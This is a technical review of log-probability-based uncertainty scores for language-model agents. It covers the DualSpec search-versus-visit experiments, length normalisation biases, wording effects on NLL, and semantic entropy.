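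OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as of November 2026, lists log-probabilities as unsupported unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, described in the guide as the company's "most intelligent model yet", do not. Developers can therefore obtain the score from the first three models only by turning off the reasoning an agent would normally do before acting. The log-probability option in OpenAI's main API applies to message text, so an agent that searches through function calls may get no log-probabilities for its queries.

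An interface that supports log-probabilities may not return enough of them to compute token entropy. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers compared earlier models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4 all returned the log-probability of each token they wrote, which is enough to compute the mean NLL. Requests for two or more alternatives per position caused server errors on all but GPT-5.1. One developer later got twenty alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on its smaller version.

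Google has withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer Gemini models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that requests for them had suddenly begun to fail on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. One also lost access on Gemini 2.5. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user called J_Kvt found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities but 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them.

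Oh and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for their agent experiments partly because most proprietary models did not provide log-probabilities. Small open models performed too poorly on their customer-service tasks to be useful, so they used a large open model, Kimi-K2.5, as the alternative.

An open model can also score a closed model's text, but the score measures how unlikely the text is under the open model. Oh and colleagues ran a related test on messages from a simulated customer, which was itself a language model. The uncertainty computed from the simulator's own probabilities generally differed widely from the values that the agent's model assigned to the same messages. A separate model instructed to predict the customer's next message came closer to the simulator's values in many cases.

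## Search and page-visit decisions compared in a research agent

To make research agents faster, Zhong and colleagues asked whether an agent could skip the reasoning trace before some actions and still answer as many questions correctly. They used the mean NLL to compare the agent's two main actions, Search and Visit, and based a system called DualSpec on the difference they found.

### Two tools, two model families, three benchmarks

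The agents in the study search slightly more often than they visit pages, because they query again when results are disappointing. This pair of tools is common. *WebAnchor* (2026) describes a web agent with the same two, except that its Visit action takes an address but no extraction instruction.

Zhong and colleagues tested two families of open models. The MiroMind Team's *MiroThinker* (2025) introduces models with 8, 30 and 72 billion parameters, trained to do research with web search and other tools. Qwen3 is a general-purpose family from Alibaba. Each test paired a large model with a small one: MiroThinker-72B with the 8B or 30B version, and Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-4B. To fit each model on one GPU, Zhong and colleagues compressed the MiroThinker weights to four bits each and used an eight-bit version of Qwen3.

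Their main benchmark was the text-only part of GAIA, which has 103 questions that require looking things up and combining the results. According to *ReThinker* (2026), 39 of them take a person fewer than five steps, 52 take five to ten, and 12 take more than ten. The second benchmark, XBench-DeepSearch, has 100 questions in Chinese, nearly a third of them about entertainment and media. The third, Seal-0, comes from *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It has 111 questions that lead to conflicting or unhelpful search results. Several models, including GPT-4.1, failed each question in all of 10 to 15 attempts.

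### The score with and without reasoning

Zhong and colleagues had the models write actions with and without a reasoning trace, and compared the average log-probability per token, which is the mean NLL with its sign reversed. Without reasoning, Search actions had lower log-probabilities than Visit actions. With reasoning, log-probabilities rose for both, but more for Search.

Their explanation is that a search turns a vague aim into specific words, and many wordings would be reasonable. A visit picks from a short list of pages the search engine has already returned, so reasoning has less to narrow down. They compare Search to "System 2" in psychology, which is slow, deliberate thought, and Visit to "System 1", which is fast and intuitive.

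Extra context cannot raise entropy on average, so some fall in the score is expected whatever the quality of the actions. The larger fall for Search is more informative, but the two actions differ in length and format. The model can copy a page address from the search results, which lowers the average for a page visit even if the extraction instruction is as uncertain as a query. The actions also occur in different states, because an agent usually visits a page after a search has returned candidates. Comparing queries with extraction instructions alone would remove one of these differences, the effect of copied addresses.

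Zhong and colleagues also did not test whether the score distinguishes good actions from bad ones of the same type. Searches could have a higher mean NLL than visits on average even if the score were useless for choosing between two queries. The case for treating the two actions differently therefore depends on other measurements.

### How much the agent writes before each action

Across the models and benchmarks, the reasoning before a Search was 1.65 to 2.95 times as long as the reasoning before a Visit. This measure doesn't depend on token probabilities, and it suggests that writing a query takes more thought than choosing a page. However, Zhong and colleagues observe that long reasoning traces often include an analysis of the whole task or a summary that is useful several steps later. An agent that has run out of pages to open may be reviewing its progress as well as writing a query.

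They also measured how closely two methods that use less compute reproduce what the large model does after reasoning. One uses a small model that reasons first, and the other uses the large model without reasoning. For Search, they compared queries by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The small model's queries were closer to those the large model wrote after reasoning. For Visit, the large model without reasoning came closer, both in the page it chose and in the instruction it wrote.

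Zhong and colleagues call the large model with reasoning the "Oracle", but matching it shows only that the small model's output is similar, not that it is correct. The larger MiroThinker model answered 38 of the 103 GAIA questions wrong, so some of the queries that the small model matched well were presumably poor.

### Replacing one type of action at a time

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed how the agent produced one type of action and left the other unchanged. MiroThinker answered 63.11% of the GAIA questions correctly when the large model reasoned before every action. Removing the reasoning before Search reduced this to 57.28%, while removing it before Visit gave 64.08%. The table gives all the results as numbers of questions.

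| Change to the agent | MiroThinker, correct out of 103 | Qwen3, correct out of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 30 |
| Search: small model with reasoning | 65 | 30 |
| Search: large model without reasoning | 59 | 24 |
| Search: small model without reasoning | 57 | 23 |
| Visit: small model with reasoning | 58 | 23 |
| Visit: large model without reasoning | 66 | 29 |
| Visit: small model without reasoning | 56 | 25 |

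Removing the large model's reasoning before Search reduced the number of correct answers by six in each model family. Removing it before Visit raised the number by one for MiroThinker and lowered it by one for Qwen3.

These differences are small compared with how much an agent's score can vary between identical runs. All fourteen results are whole numbers of questions, which suggests that each setup was run only once, since averages over several runs would usually include fractions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Depending on the agent and its settings, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points.

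If research agents are about as random on each question, the standard deviation on 103 questions would be 3.3 points. The difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, or about five questions. The noise may be somewhat lower, since the MiroMind Team ran its own models eight times on the same GAIA questions and reported error bars of 1.5 points for the 72B model and 3.2 for the 8B model. Either way, a change of one question is within the noise, and a single loss of six could be due to chance.

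Knowing which questions changed would help, because the same totals can come from different numbers of gains and losses. If MiroThinker lost six questions and gained none, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time when gains and losses are equally likely. If it lost twelve and gained six, the figure would be 24%.

The overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. In both families, the same three setups scored within one question of one another, and the other four scored five to nine questions below the original agent. The experiment therefore supports treating the two actions differently, with reasoning before Search and a large model for Visit, whether or not mean NLL is a good measure of uncertainty.

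A low NLL may not mean that a decision is easy. Visits have a lower mean NLL than searches, but when a small model made the visit decisions, the agent answered seven fewer questions correctly in each family, even when the small model reasoned first. The large model's NLL may be low on visits because it uses information that the small model lacks.

### Other explanations for the lost questions

The agents in this experiment scored well below MiroThinker's reported results. The MiroMind Team reports 81.9% for the 72B model on the same 103 questions, or about 84 correct, compared with 65 in the replacement experiment. Even the 8B model averaged 66.4%. Compression and the choice of search engine may each explain part of the gap, since Zhong and colleagues used Bing and the MiroMind Team used Google. The gap is about three times as large as the effect of removing reasoning before Search, so that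 effect might change in a better-performing setup.

Removing a reasoning trace also removes the notes in it. To save space, the MiroMind Team's agent keeps only the five most recent tool results in its context, but it keeps every trace, so its record of an older page may be whatever it wrote about that page while reasoning. Zhong and colleagues built their agent on the same team's framework. If they kept this setting, an agent that skipped reasoning before Search could have failed because its context no longer held what it had read, even if its queries were as good as before. Skipping the shorter traces before Visit would have lost fewer notes. The small reasoning model, which did not reduce performance when it took over Search, still wrote notes.

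The need for reasoning also varies among searches. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design*, compared the actions of search agents with and without reasoning. The actions matched 73.4% of the time at the first step, but only about 40% on average over all steps and as little as 11% in later steps. The researchers attribute the high rate at the start to the task being simple, since the agent mostly has to pick out names and keywords from the question. A later query has to take account of everything the agent has found.

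SPAgent decides when to skip reasoning based on the agent's progress through the task, not the type of action. It samples several actions without reasoning and has the model rate each one from 1 to 5. Once every rating at a step falls below a threshold, the agent goes back to reasoning before it acts, and uses the actions sampled without reasoning only to start tool calls early. This made the agent up to 1.65 times as fast with similar accuracy. An average over all searches, such as the mean NLL that Zhong and colleagues report, combines the easy first queries with the harder later ones.

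### How DualSpec drafts and checks an action

DualSpec prepares two drafts at every step. The small model writes a reasoning trace and an action, while the large model writes an action without reasoning. If the small model's action is a search, DualSpec keeps the small model's draft. If the action is a page visit, DualSpec uses the large model's draft unless the small model's trace exceeds a set length. It keeps the small model's draft in that case because a long trace may contain analysis that later steps need.

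The large model then acts as a verifier. It reads the recent steps and the draft, and a prompt asks whether the agent is making progress, to be answered Yes or No. The prompt lists reasons to answer No: the agent is repeating similar queries or returning to the same pages, its final answer lacks support in the search results, or its queries are vague or irrelevant. DualSpec turns the probabilities of the two answers into a score,

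$$\text{verifier score} = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No}).$$

The score is the log-odds of acceptance. It is 1.39 if Yes has a probability of 0.8 and No has 0.2, and zero if the two are equally likely. DualSpec carries out the drafted step if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the large model repeats the step with full reasoning. The check is quick because the verifier only has to read the draft and produce one word.

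Zhong and colleagues chose the threshold on a separate part of GAIA so that the large model would redo about 20% of steps, and used the same threshold in all their experiments. When they varied the threshold, accuracy rose as the large model redid more steps, then levelled off once it redid around 20% to 30% of them.

DualSpec chooses between drafts by the type of action and the length of the trace, and accepts them by the verifier's judgement. It does not use the mean NLL while it runs. The mean NLL and the verifier's judgement can disagree sharply. An agent stuck in a loop may repeat a query with high probability at every token, which gives a low mean NLL, but the first reason to reject listed in the verifier's prompt is repetition. A useful query in unusual words would have a high mean NLL and could still get a confident Yes from the verifier.

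There is some evidence that the verifier's score tracks success. Zhong and colleagues had the large models score steps drafted by the small ones on GAIA and XBench. Attempts that ended in a correct answer had a higher average score. They also had a higher 25th-percentile score, which gives more weight to the doubtful steps. This relates the score to the outcome of whole attempts, not to the correctness of single steps. Zhong and colleagues did not run the same test on the mean NLL, so the study can't show which is the better warning.

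### The speedup and where it comes from

DualSpec was on average about twice as fast as the large model reasoning at every step, with about the same accuracy. The speedup ranged from 1.33 to 3.28 times, depending on the models and the benchmark. It averaged 1.8 times for MiroThinker-72B with the 8B model, 2.6 times with the 30B model, and 1.5 times for the Qwen3 pair. The 30B model gave the largest gain because it runs quickly, using only about three billion of its parameters for each token, and because the large model had to redo fewer of its steps.

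To see how much the mixed drafting contributed, Zhong and colleagues kept the verifier but used a single drafting method for every action. On GAIA, the 72B and 8B MiroThinker models answered 65 questions correctly with mixed drafts, 61 when the large model drafted everything without reasoning, and 58 when the small model drafted everything with reasoning. Mixed drafting therefore improved accuracy but not speed, since it cut the time by 42% compared with full reasoning, while drafting everything with the large model cut it by 45%.

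With the Qwen3 models, the corresponding results on GAIA were 31, 28 and 26. On XBench's 100 questions, mixed drafts beat the better of the two alternatives by one question in both model families. Mixed drafting came first in all four comparisons, but by only one to four questions, which is within run-to-run noise. The system's speed is good evidence that an agent can skip much of the large model's reasoning if something checks the drafts, but much weaker evidence that sorting actions into Search and Visit is the best way to decide which reasoning to skip.

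A mistake by the verifier also does little harm in this setting. If it accepts a poor query, the agent loses some time and can search again. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, point out that such checks cover one step at a time in tasks whose actions do not change anything. Their own system is for agents that also modify records, such as customer orders. It lets a small model carry out lookups freely, but holds back the first action that would change something until the large model has reviewed the small model's draft. On two sets of customer-service tasks, the system came within one percentage point of the large model's success rate and took 41% to 54% as long. It calls on the large model based on whether an action can be undone, not on how uncertain the small model is.

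## How action length changes the score

A search query is often a few words long, while the extraction instruction for a page visit can be a full sentence. The result of comparing their mean NLLs therefore depends partly on how dividing by length affects short and long actions.

### Why researchers divide by length

An action's total NLL is the sum of its tokens' NLLs, none of which can be negative. If tokens average 0.5 nats, a five-token action has a total NLL of 2.5 nats and a fifty-token action has 25. Ranking actions by total NLL would therefore put nearly all the long ones at the uncertain end.

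Malinin and Gales corrected for length by dividing every uncertainty measure by the number of tokens, an idea borrowed from the entropy rate (entropy per symbol) in information theory. They tested this on speech recognition and translation using the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much average quality improves as the most uncertain outputs are discarded. A PRR of 0 means random discarding and 1 means a perfect ordering. For the NLL of a single output, dividing by length raised the PRR from 0.56 to 0.69 on clean speech, from 0.27 to 0.67 on the much harder AMI recordings, and from 0.31 to 0.47 on translated news.

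Dividing by length made one result clearly worse. Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to a system that translates from English to German, and it tended to copy the French. A measure of disagreement between the models in their ensemble distinguished these inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.88 before dividing by length and 0.80 after. Their likely explanation is that a long copied sentence often contains a token that the system fails to copy. The models disagree sharply at that token, but averaging over the whole sentence hides the disagreement.

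Dividing by length is still common. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) does this and cites Malinin and Gales for the reason.

### The assumption behind the division

Kuhn and colleagues point out that dividing by length means assuming that a text's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. If longer texts are more uncertain, division removes part of what the researcher wants to measure.

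They compared entropy estimates with and without dividing by length on two sets of questions. Dividing had a large effect on CoQA, where the reference answers include both short and longer ones, and none on TriviaQA, where they are mostly single words or very short phrases. The TriviaQA result is expected, because dividing every total by the same number cannot change the ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reports a similar result for short answers to questions about images. Normalising the probabilities changed the AUROC by at most 0.01 on five datasets, sometimes up and sometimes down. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers.

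The assumption fails in school mathematics. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that longer solutions were more often wrong, presumably because harder problems need more steps. Total NLL, which rises with length, predicted errors slightly better than mean NLL, with a PRR of 0.32 against 0.30 for one model and 0.30 against 0.25 for another.

### How predictable tokens dilute the mean

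The mean token log-likelihood can mislead even when length is unrelated to quality, because it gives every token equal weight. If an action has four tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the model then adds tokens with probability 0.99, the mean rises even though the probabilities of the first four tokens haven't changed.

| Action | Tokens | Total NLL | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens at 0.5 | 4 | 2.77 | 0.69 |
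| With 8 tokens at 0.99 | 12 | 2.85 | 0.24 |
| With 16 tokens at 0.99 | 20 | 2.93 | 0.15 |
| With 100 tokens at 0.99 | 104 | 3.78 | 0.04 |

Eight extra tokens hardly change the total but cut the mean by about two thirds. The choice is as open as before. If each of the four original tokens had one equally likely alternative, there are still sixteen ways to fill those positions. A four-token action would have the same mean of 0.24 if each token had a probability of 0.79, but that choice would be much narrower.

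The total is not immune to length either. A hundred near-certain tokens add 1.01 nats, more than a single 50/50 choice does.

Suppose a short query has six tokens with probability 0.6 each, and a long instruction has thirty tokens, six with probability 0.4 each and the rest, such as "the" and "of", with probability 0.97 each. The query has a total NLL of 3.06 and a mean of 0.51, while the instruction has a total of 6.23 and a mean of 0.21. The instruction is therefore about twice as uncertain as the query by total NLL but less than half as uncertain by mean NLL.

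Tool-call syntax also dilutes the mean, sometimes more for one action than for another. A Visit command has two fields, an address and an instruction, so it may need more syntax than a Search command. If the search needed eight of the near-certain tokens in the table and the visit needed sixteen, their means would be 0.24 and 0.15, even if their content were equally uncertain. Ye and colleagues found that leaving out such tokens barely changed how well scores ranked function calls, so the problem may be more serious when comparing actions with different formats.

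Recommendation systems that write out product names face a similar problem. They often restrict the model to names in a catalogue, so after the first few tokens there may be only one valid continuation. *LBR* (2026) argues that length normalisation fails here because it counts these forced tokens as if they were as informative as the others. It describes an earlier system, D3, which removes the forced tokens and does not divide by length, on the grounds that the remaining lengths are nearly identical. According to *LBR*, a substantial length bias remains.

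### Evidence that the mean falls with length

Predictable tokens dilute the average in real text much as they do in the example, because the first words of a phrase often determine the rest. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model choosing a category for a news article. Once the model has written "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, which raises the label's average log-likelihood whether or not the label fits the article.

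Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, measured the effect in solutions to 800 mathematics problems. Four models wrote five solutions each per problem, and a smaller model scored all twenty by average log-probability. Developers sometimes use this score to choose training data, on the theory that high-scoring text suits the model they want to train. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring solutions per problem and found that these had longer reasoning steps than the rest.

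They attribute this to the first token of each step, which is usually hard to predict because the reasoning could go in several directions. Two of their example steps begin "But again". One has eight tokens and a mean NLL of 2.15, while the other has 67 tokens and a mean of 0.41. The longer step has the higher total, about 27 nats against 17. Without the first token, the means would still be about 1.51 and 0.33, so that token explains only part of the difference.

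Vashurin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a model's scores for its own output. They used three models with eight or nine billion parameters, and up to 2,000 examples from each of eight translation datasets, a summarisation dataset and a set of mathematics problems. For each combination of model and dataset, they fitted a straight line relating uncertainty to length. In translation, the total NLL rose with length in all 24 combinations. The mean NLL fell in all 24, and the fall was statistically significant in 22. Translation quality was mostly unrelated or only weakly related to length.

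For summaries, dividing the total NLL by length made the score depend more strongly on length, but in the opposite direction. On a common scale, the slopes for the total were 0.14 for one model and 0.05 for another, while the slopes for the mean were −0.26 and −0.30.

The score is also noisier for shorter actions. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) cites a theorem that as a sampled text gets longer, its mean NLL approaches the average token entropy along that text. Most queries are too short for this convergence to reduce the noise much. If every token is an independent choice with a 0.75/0.25 split, the mean NLL has a standard deviation of 0.24 nats for a four-token action and 0.06 for a 64-token one. An operator who flags the highest tenth of scores would then flag mostly short actions, even if short and long actions had the same average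 score.

Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, which may split one word in two and leave a similar word whole. *Under the Influence* (2026), which compares the probabilities of pairs of sentences, notes that "himself" takes two tokens in its models while the other reflexive pronouns take one. It concludes that normalisation replaces one length bias with another that depends on the tokeniser, and reports both summed and normalised scores.

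### Graders that favour short answers

A length bias in the score can go unnoticed if the method for grading answers is also biased by length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty measures with seven grading methods, using four models and four question-answering datasets.

ROUGE-L F1, a common grading method, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. It then combines the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers with the fraction of the answer that it covers. If the reference is "Royal Danish Academy", an identical answer scores 1. "He studied architecture at the Royal Danish Academy in Copenhagen" is also correct, but only three of its ten words match, so it scores 0.46. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the grader would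 mark it wrong.

When a grader marks a long, correct answer wrong, the total NLL appears to have detected an error, because it tends to be higher for longer answers. The mean NLL tends to be lower for long answers, so the same mistake counts against it. Santilli and colleagues show that grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty measure pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but should not change the ranking of measures, whereas errors that share a bias with a measure can change it.

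This effect can be large. In their experiments, counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty measures when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when the grader was a language model. The researchers had four people judge each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust, and the language-model graders agreed most closely with the human judgments.

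Kuhn and colleagues graded their answers with ROUGE-L, so some of the effect of length normalisation on CoQA could come from the grader. A study of agents could have the same problem if its grader gave short queries higher scores.

### Regressing length out

Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction that uses the fitted line. For an action of $n$ tokens with score $u$, the corrected score is

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha n + \beta),$$

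where $\alpha$ is the slope of the line and $\beta$ its intercept. The result shows whether an output is more or less uncertain than is typical for its length. Suppose the line for an agent's actions is 0.50 − 0.01$n$. The six-token query above, with a mean of 0.51, scores 0.07 above the line, and the thirty-token instruction, with a mean of 0.21, scores 0.01 above it. The gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06.

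When quality depends on length, the method also fits a line that predicts quality from length in graded examples, then subtracts the predicted quality from the uncertainty score. In mathematics, where longer solutions are more often wrong, this raises the uncertainty of long solutions. The correction replaces a misleading length trend with a useful one, but it requires graded examples.

The table shows the PRR for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after correction.

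| Task | Total NLL | Total, corrected | Mean NLL | Mean, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English (2014 set) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Finnish to English | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In the Finnish set, the total had a strong length trend, and correcting it removed most of the total's disadvantage. The correction changed nothing for the mean, which had no significant length trend. With one common measure of translation quality, the correction improved the mean's PRR by an average of 0.05 across all the translation sets and models. It made a few individual results slightly worse.

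A straight line may not describe how the score changes with length when actions are very short. In the dilution example, the first eight extra tokens lower the mean by 0.45, and the next eight lower it by only 0.09. Vashurin and colleagues also tried curves and found no consistent improvement in translation, but a five-token query is on the steep part of the dilution curve.

Wang and colleagues instead base their correction on the proportion of tokens that begin a step. They use regression to estimate how much this proportion affects the average log-probability, then subtract that amount. They also tried leaving out the first token of every step. Compared with the best earlier selection method, training on the solutions chosen by the regression improved accuracy by about 9% on average, and leaving out first tokens improved it by about 6%. These results are about choosing training data, so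 they don't show that either correction would help identify bad actions.

Regression is harder to use for comparing searches with page visits, because length is correlated with action type. If visits are usually longer, fitting a single line to both types may make a real difference between them look like an effect of length. Fitting a separate line to each type also hides the difference, because the corrected scores of each type then always average zero. A regression with a shared slope and a separate intercept for each type could estimate the difference if the two types overlap in length.

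### What a fair comparison would need

Zhong and colleagues compare Search and Visit only by mean log-likelihood and report neither the totals nor the lengths of the actions. A fairer comparison would first state whether the score covers only the query and the instruction, or also the page address, the tool-call syntax and the token that ends the action.

A study could compare queries and instructions with the same number of tokens. Total and mean log-likelihood would then give the same ranking, so the choice to divide by length would not matter. But a six-token instruction or a thirty-token query may be unusual, so the result might not apply to typical actions.

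Reporting both the total and the mean for every action would help show whether a ranking depends on dividing by length. If a query is shorter than an instruction but has a higher total, its mean must also be higher, so it ranks higher with or without the division. If the query has a lower total but a higher mean, as with the six-token query and the thirty-token instruction, it ranks higher only because of the division.

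## How wording changes the score

Two queries with the same number of tokens can get very different scores if one uses less common words. An agent can look up where Jørn Utzon studied using many different queries, so the model divides the probability of that one decision among them.

### Entropy of meaning and entropy of wording

Suppose that every action in a given state has one meaning, $m$, such as "find out where Utzon studied". *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls this kind of grouping a coarsening, a function that maps many strings to one category. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. The probability of an action is then the probability of its meaning multiplied by the probability of its wording, given that meaning:

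$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(m \mid s)\; p(a \mid m, s).$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) = -\log p(m \mid s) \;-\; \log p(a \mid m, s).$$

Averaging both sides over all the actions the model could write gives the policy entropy:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = H(M \mid s) + \sum_{m} p(m \mid s)\, H(A \mid m, s).$$

The first term is the entropy over meanings, and the second is the average entropy of the wording within a meaning.

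Suppose an agent is certain to look up Utzon's education but has eight equally likely ways to phrase the query. The policy entropy is log 8, or 2.08 nats, all of which comes from the wording. In another state, the agent is equally likely to look up Utzon or Eero Saarinen, with only one wording for each, and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. Policy entropy is therefore three times as high in the first state, although the agent is undecided only in the second. Dividing by length doesn't change this ranking. If every query has six tokens, the score is 0.35 for any query in the first state and 0.12 for any query in the second.

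### What a single action's score includes

The total NLL of one action splits in the same way. Suppose the model has a 0.95 probability of looking up Utzon's education and, when it does, writes "Jørn Utzon education" 60% of the time and "Jørn Utzon alma mater" 2% of the time. The total NLLs of these queries are 0.56 and 3.96 nats, and the decision accounts for only 0.05 nats of each. The token probabilities of one query are enough to calculate its total NLL, but separating the decision's share from the wording's share also requires the probabilities of all the other wordings.

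One rare synonym can more than double the score. The five-token query "where did Utzon study architecture" had a score of 0.49, with a probability of 0.25 for "study". In British English, "read" can also mean to study a subject at university. If the model had written "read" instead, with a probability of 0.01, and the other probabilities had stayed the same, the score would have been 1.14.

Unusual names and quotation marks also add to the total. If the model is equally likely to write "Jørn" and "Jorn", the choice of spelling adds 0.69 nats, even if there is no uncertainty about which architect to search for. An agent may also put a phrase in quotation marks to search for those exact words. If the opening mark has a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30 nats.

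Stock phrases lower the score because their later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones. If "pros" has a probability of 0.05 and the next two words have 0.98 each, "pros and cons" has a mean NLL of 1.01, compared with 3.00 for a single word with probability 0.05. Writing "cons and pros" instead would raise the score without changing the request. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models reliably favour the conventional order of such pairs across several languages, although the strength of the preference is less consistent.

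A word's frequency also affects its score, apart from how well the word fits the context. Researchers have used surprisal, another name for a word's NLL, to predict how novel people find a metaphor. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) tested eight sizes of the Pythia model and found that word frequency predicted the novelty ratings better than surprisal did. They suggest that earlier researchers may have mistaken an effect of frequency for an effect of predictability in context. Researchers studying agents could make the same mistake if hard questions call for rare words.

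### Measurements of the effect

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the general problem in *Surface Form Competition*, a study of multiple-choice questions. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the best option listed is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is also correct but is not an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then score lower than "puddle" even if the model assigns a high probability to a bath of some kind.

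The same researchers also measured how much a small change in wording affects an answer's score. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The second answer was about 55 times less likely, although it explains the closure equally well. When the researchers reversed the order and scored the bar closing given each time, the log-probability was about −12 in both cases. Some of the four-nat difference may come from length or from the greater precision of "3:30", but neither affects how well the time explains the closure.

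One correction divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as the word "because". This removes the penalty for an answer that is rare in general. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction had the best or joint best accuracy on 10 of 16 datasets, compared with three for average log-likelihood, which is the mean NLL with its sign reversed. But the correction lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation of a passage. It scored 53.5% there, while average log-likelihood scored 77.2%.

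An operator could correct the score of a search query in the same way, by subtracting the NLL that the query would have in a neutral context. The result would show how much more probable the query is in the agent's current state than in the neutral context. It would still depend on how the model divides probability among several good wordings in that state. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the correction also penalises an answer that suits many questions, which for an agent would include a generally useful query.

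Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested how much competition between wordings affects accuracy. They added up the probability that a model gives to all the listed options, since the remainder is the most that synonyms could account for. If one option has a probability of 0.55 and the next has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, its total would be 0.45, and the first option would still win.

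On MMLU, a set of exam questions, six models gave the answer options almost no total probability on average when the prompt contained neither the question nor the options. Listing the options raised this to 67%, but accuracy differed by only about six percentage points between the two prompts. Adding the question then raised the options' probability by only about three points, but accuracy by about twelve. The list of options mostly made the models more likely to use those words, while the question helped them choose among the options. An agent's uncertainty score for an action could likewise fall just because the state came to include the words that the action needs.

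The wording of the instructions also matters. Holtzman and colleagues tried fifteen prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When the largest GPT-3 model chose the more probable label, its accuracy averaged 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points across prompts. *POSIX* (2024) proposes an index for this kind of sensitivity. The index compares the log-probability of a model's response under the prompt that produced it with its log-probability under other prompts with the same intent, adjusting for the number of tokens. For an agent, this would show how much a fixed query's score changes when the user rephrases the request.

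Other studies changed the wording of a text and measured its perplexity. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), logic problems had a perplexity of about 10 with ordinary words and about 30 when the same formulas used invented ones, a difference of about 1.1 nats per token. Perplexity did not reliably predict how well models handled the problems. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and measured perplexity with GPT-2. GPT-5.4's rewrites lowered average perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7, or by roughly 0.25 nats per token, and the other two systems' rewrites lowered it by less. The rewrites may have changed some of the content as well as the style.

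### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to estimate the entropy over meanings, the first term of the decomposition. The program samples several answers to the same question. For each pair, a smaller model trained in natural language inference checks whether one answer entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The model receives the question along with both answers, because an answer such as "Paris" makes no claim without it. Answers that entail each other go in the same group. The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the totals.

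"Semantic Uncertainty" gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy over these strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats. The difference of about 0.6 nats comes from the choice between two ways of saying Paris.

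A program that has only samples must estimate these totals. Kuhn and colleagues average the negative log-probabilities of the groups found in the sample, counting each group equally. If the sample includes both groups in the Paris example, this gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. The follow-up paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), also tests a discrete version that replaces probabilities with the share of samples in each group. Nine answers that mean Paris and one that means London would give 0.33. This version needs no token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that do not return them.

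Semantic entropy did well in early tests. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from a model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage, better than entropy over strings. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over strings.

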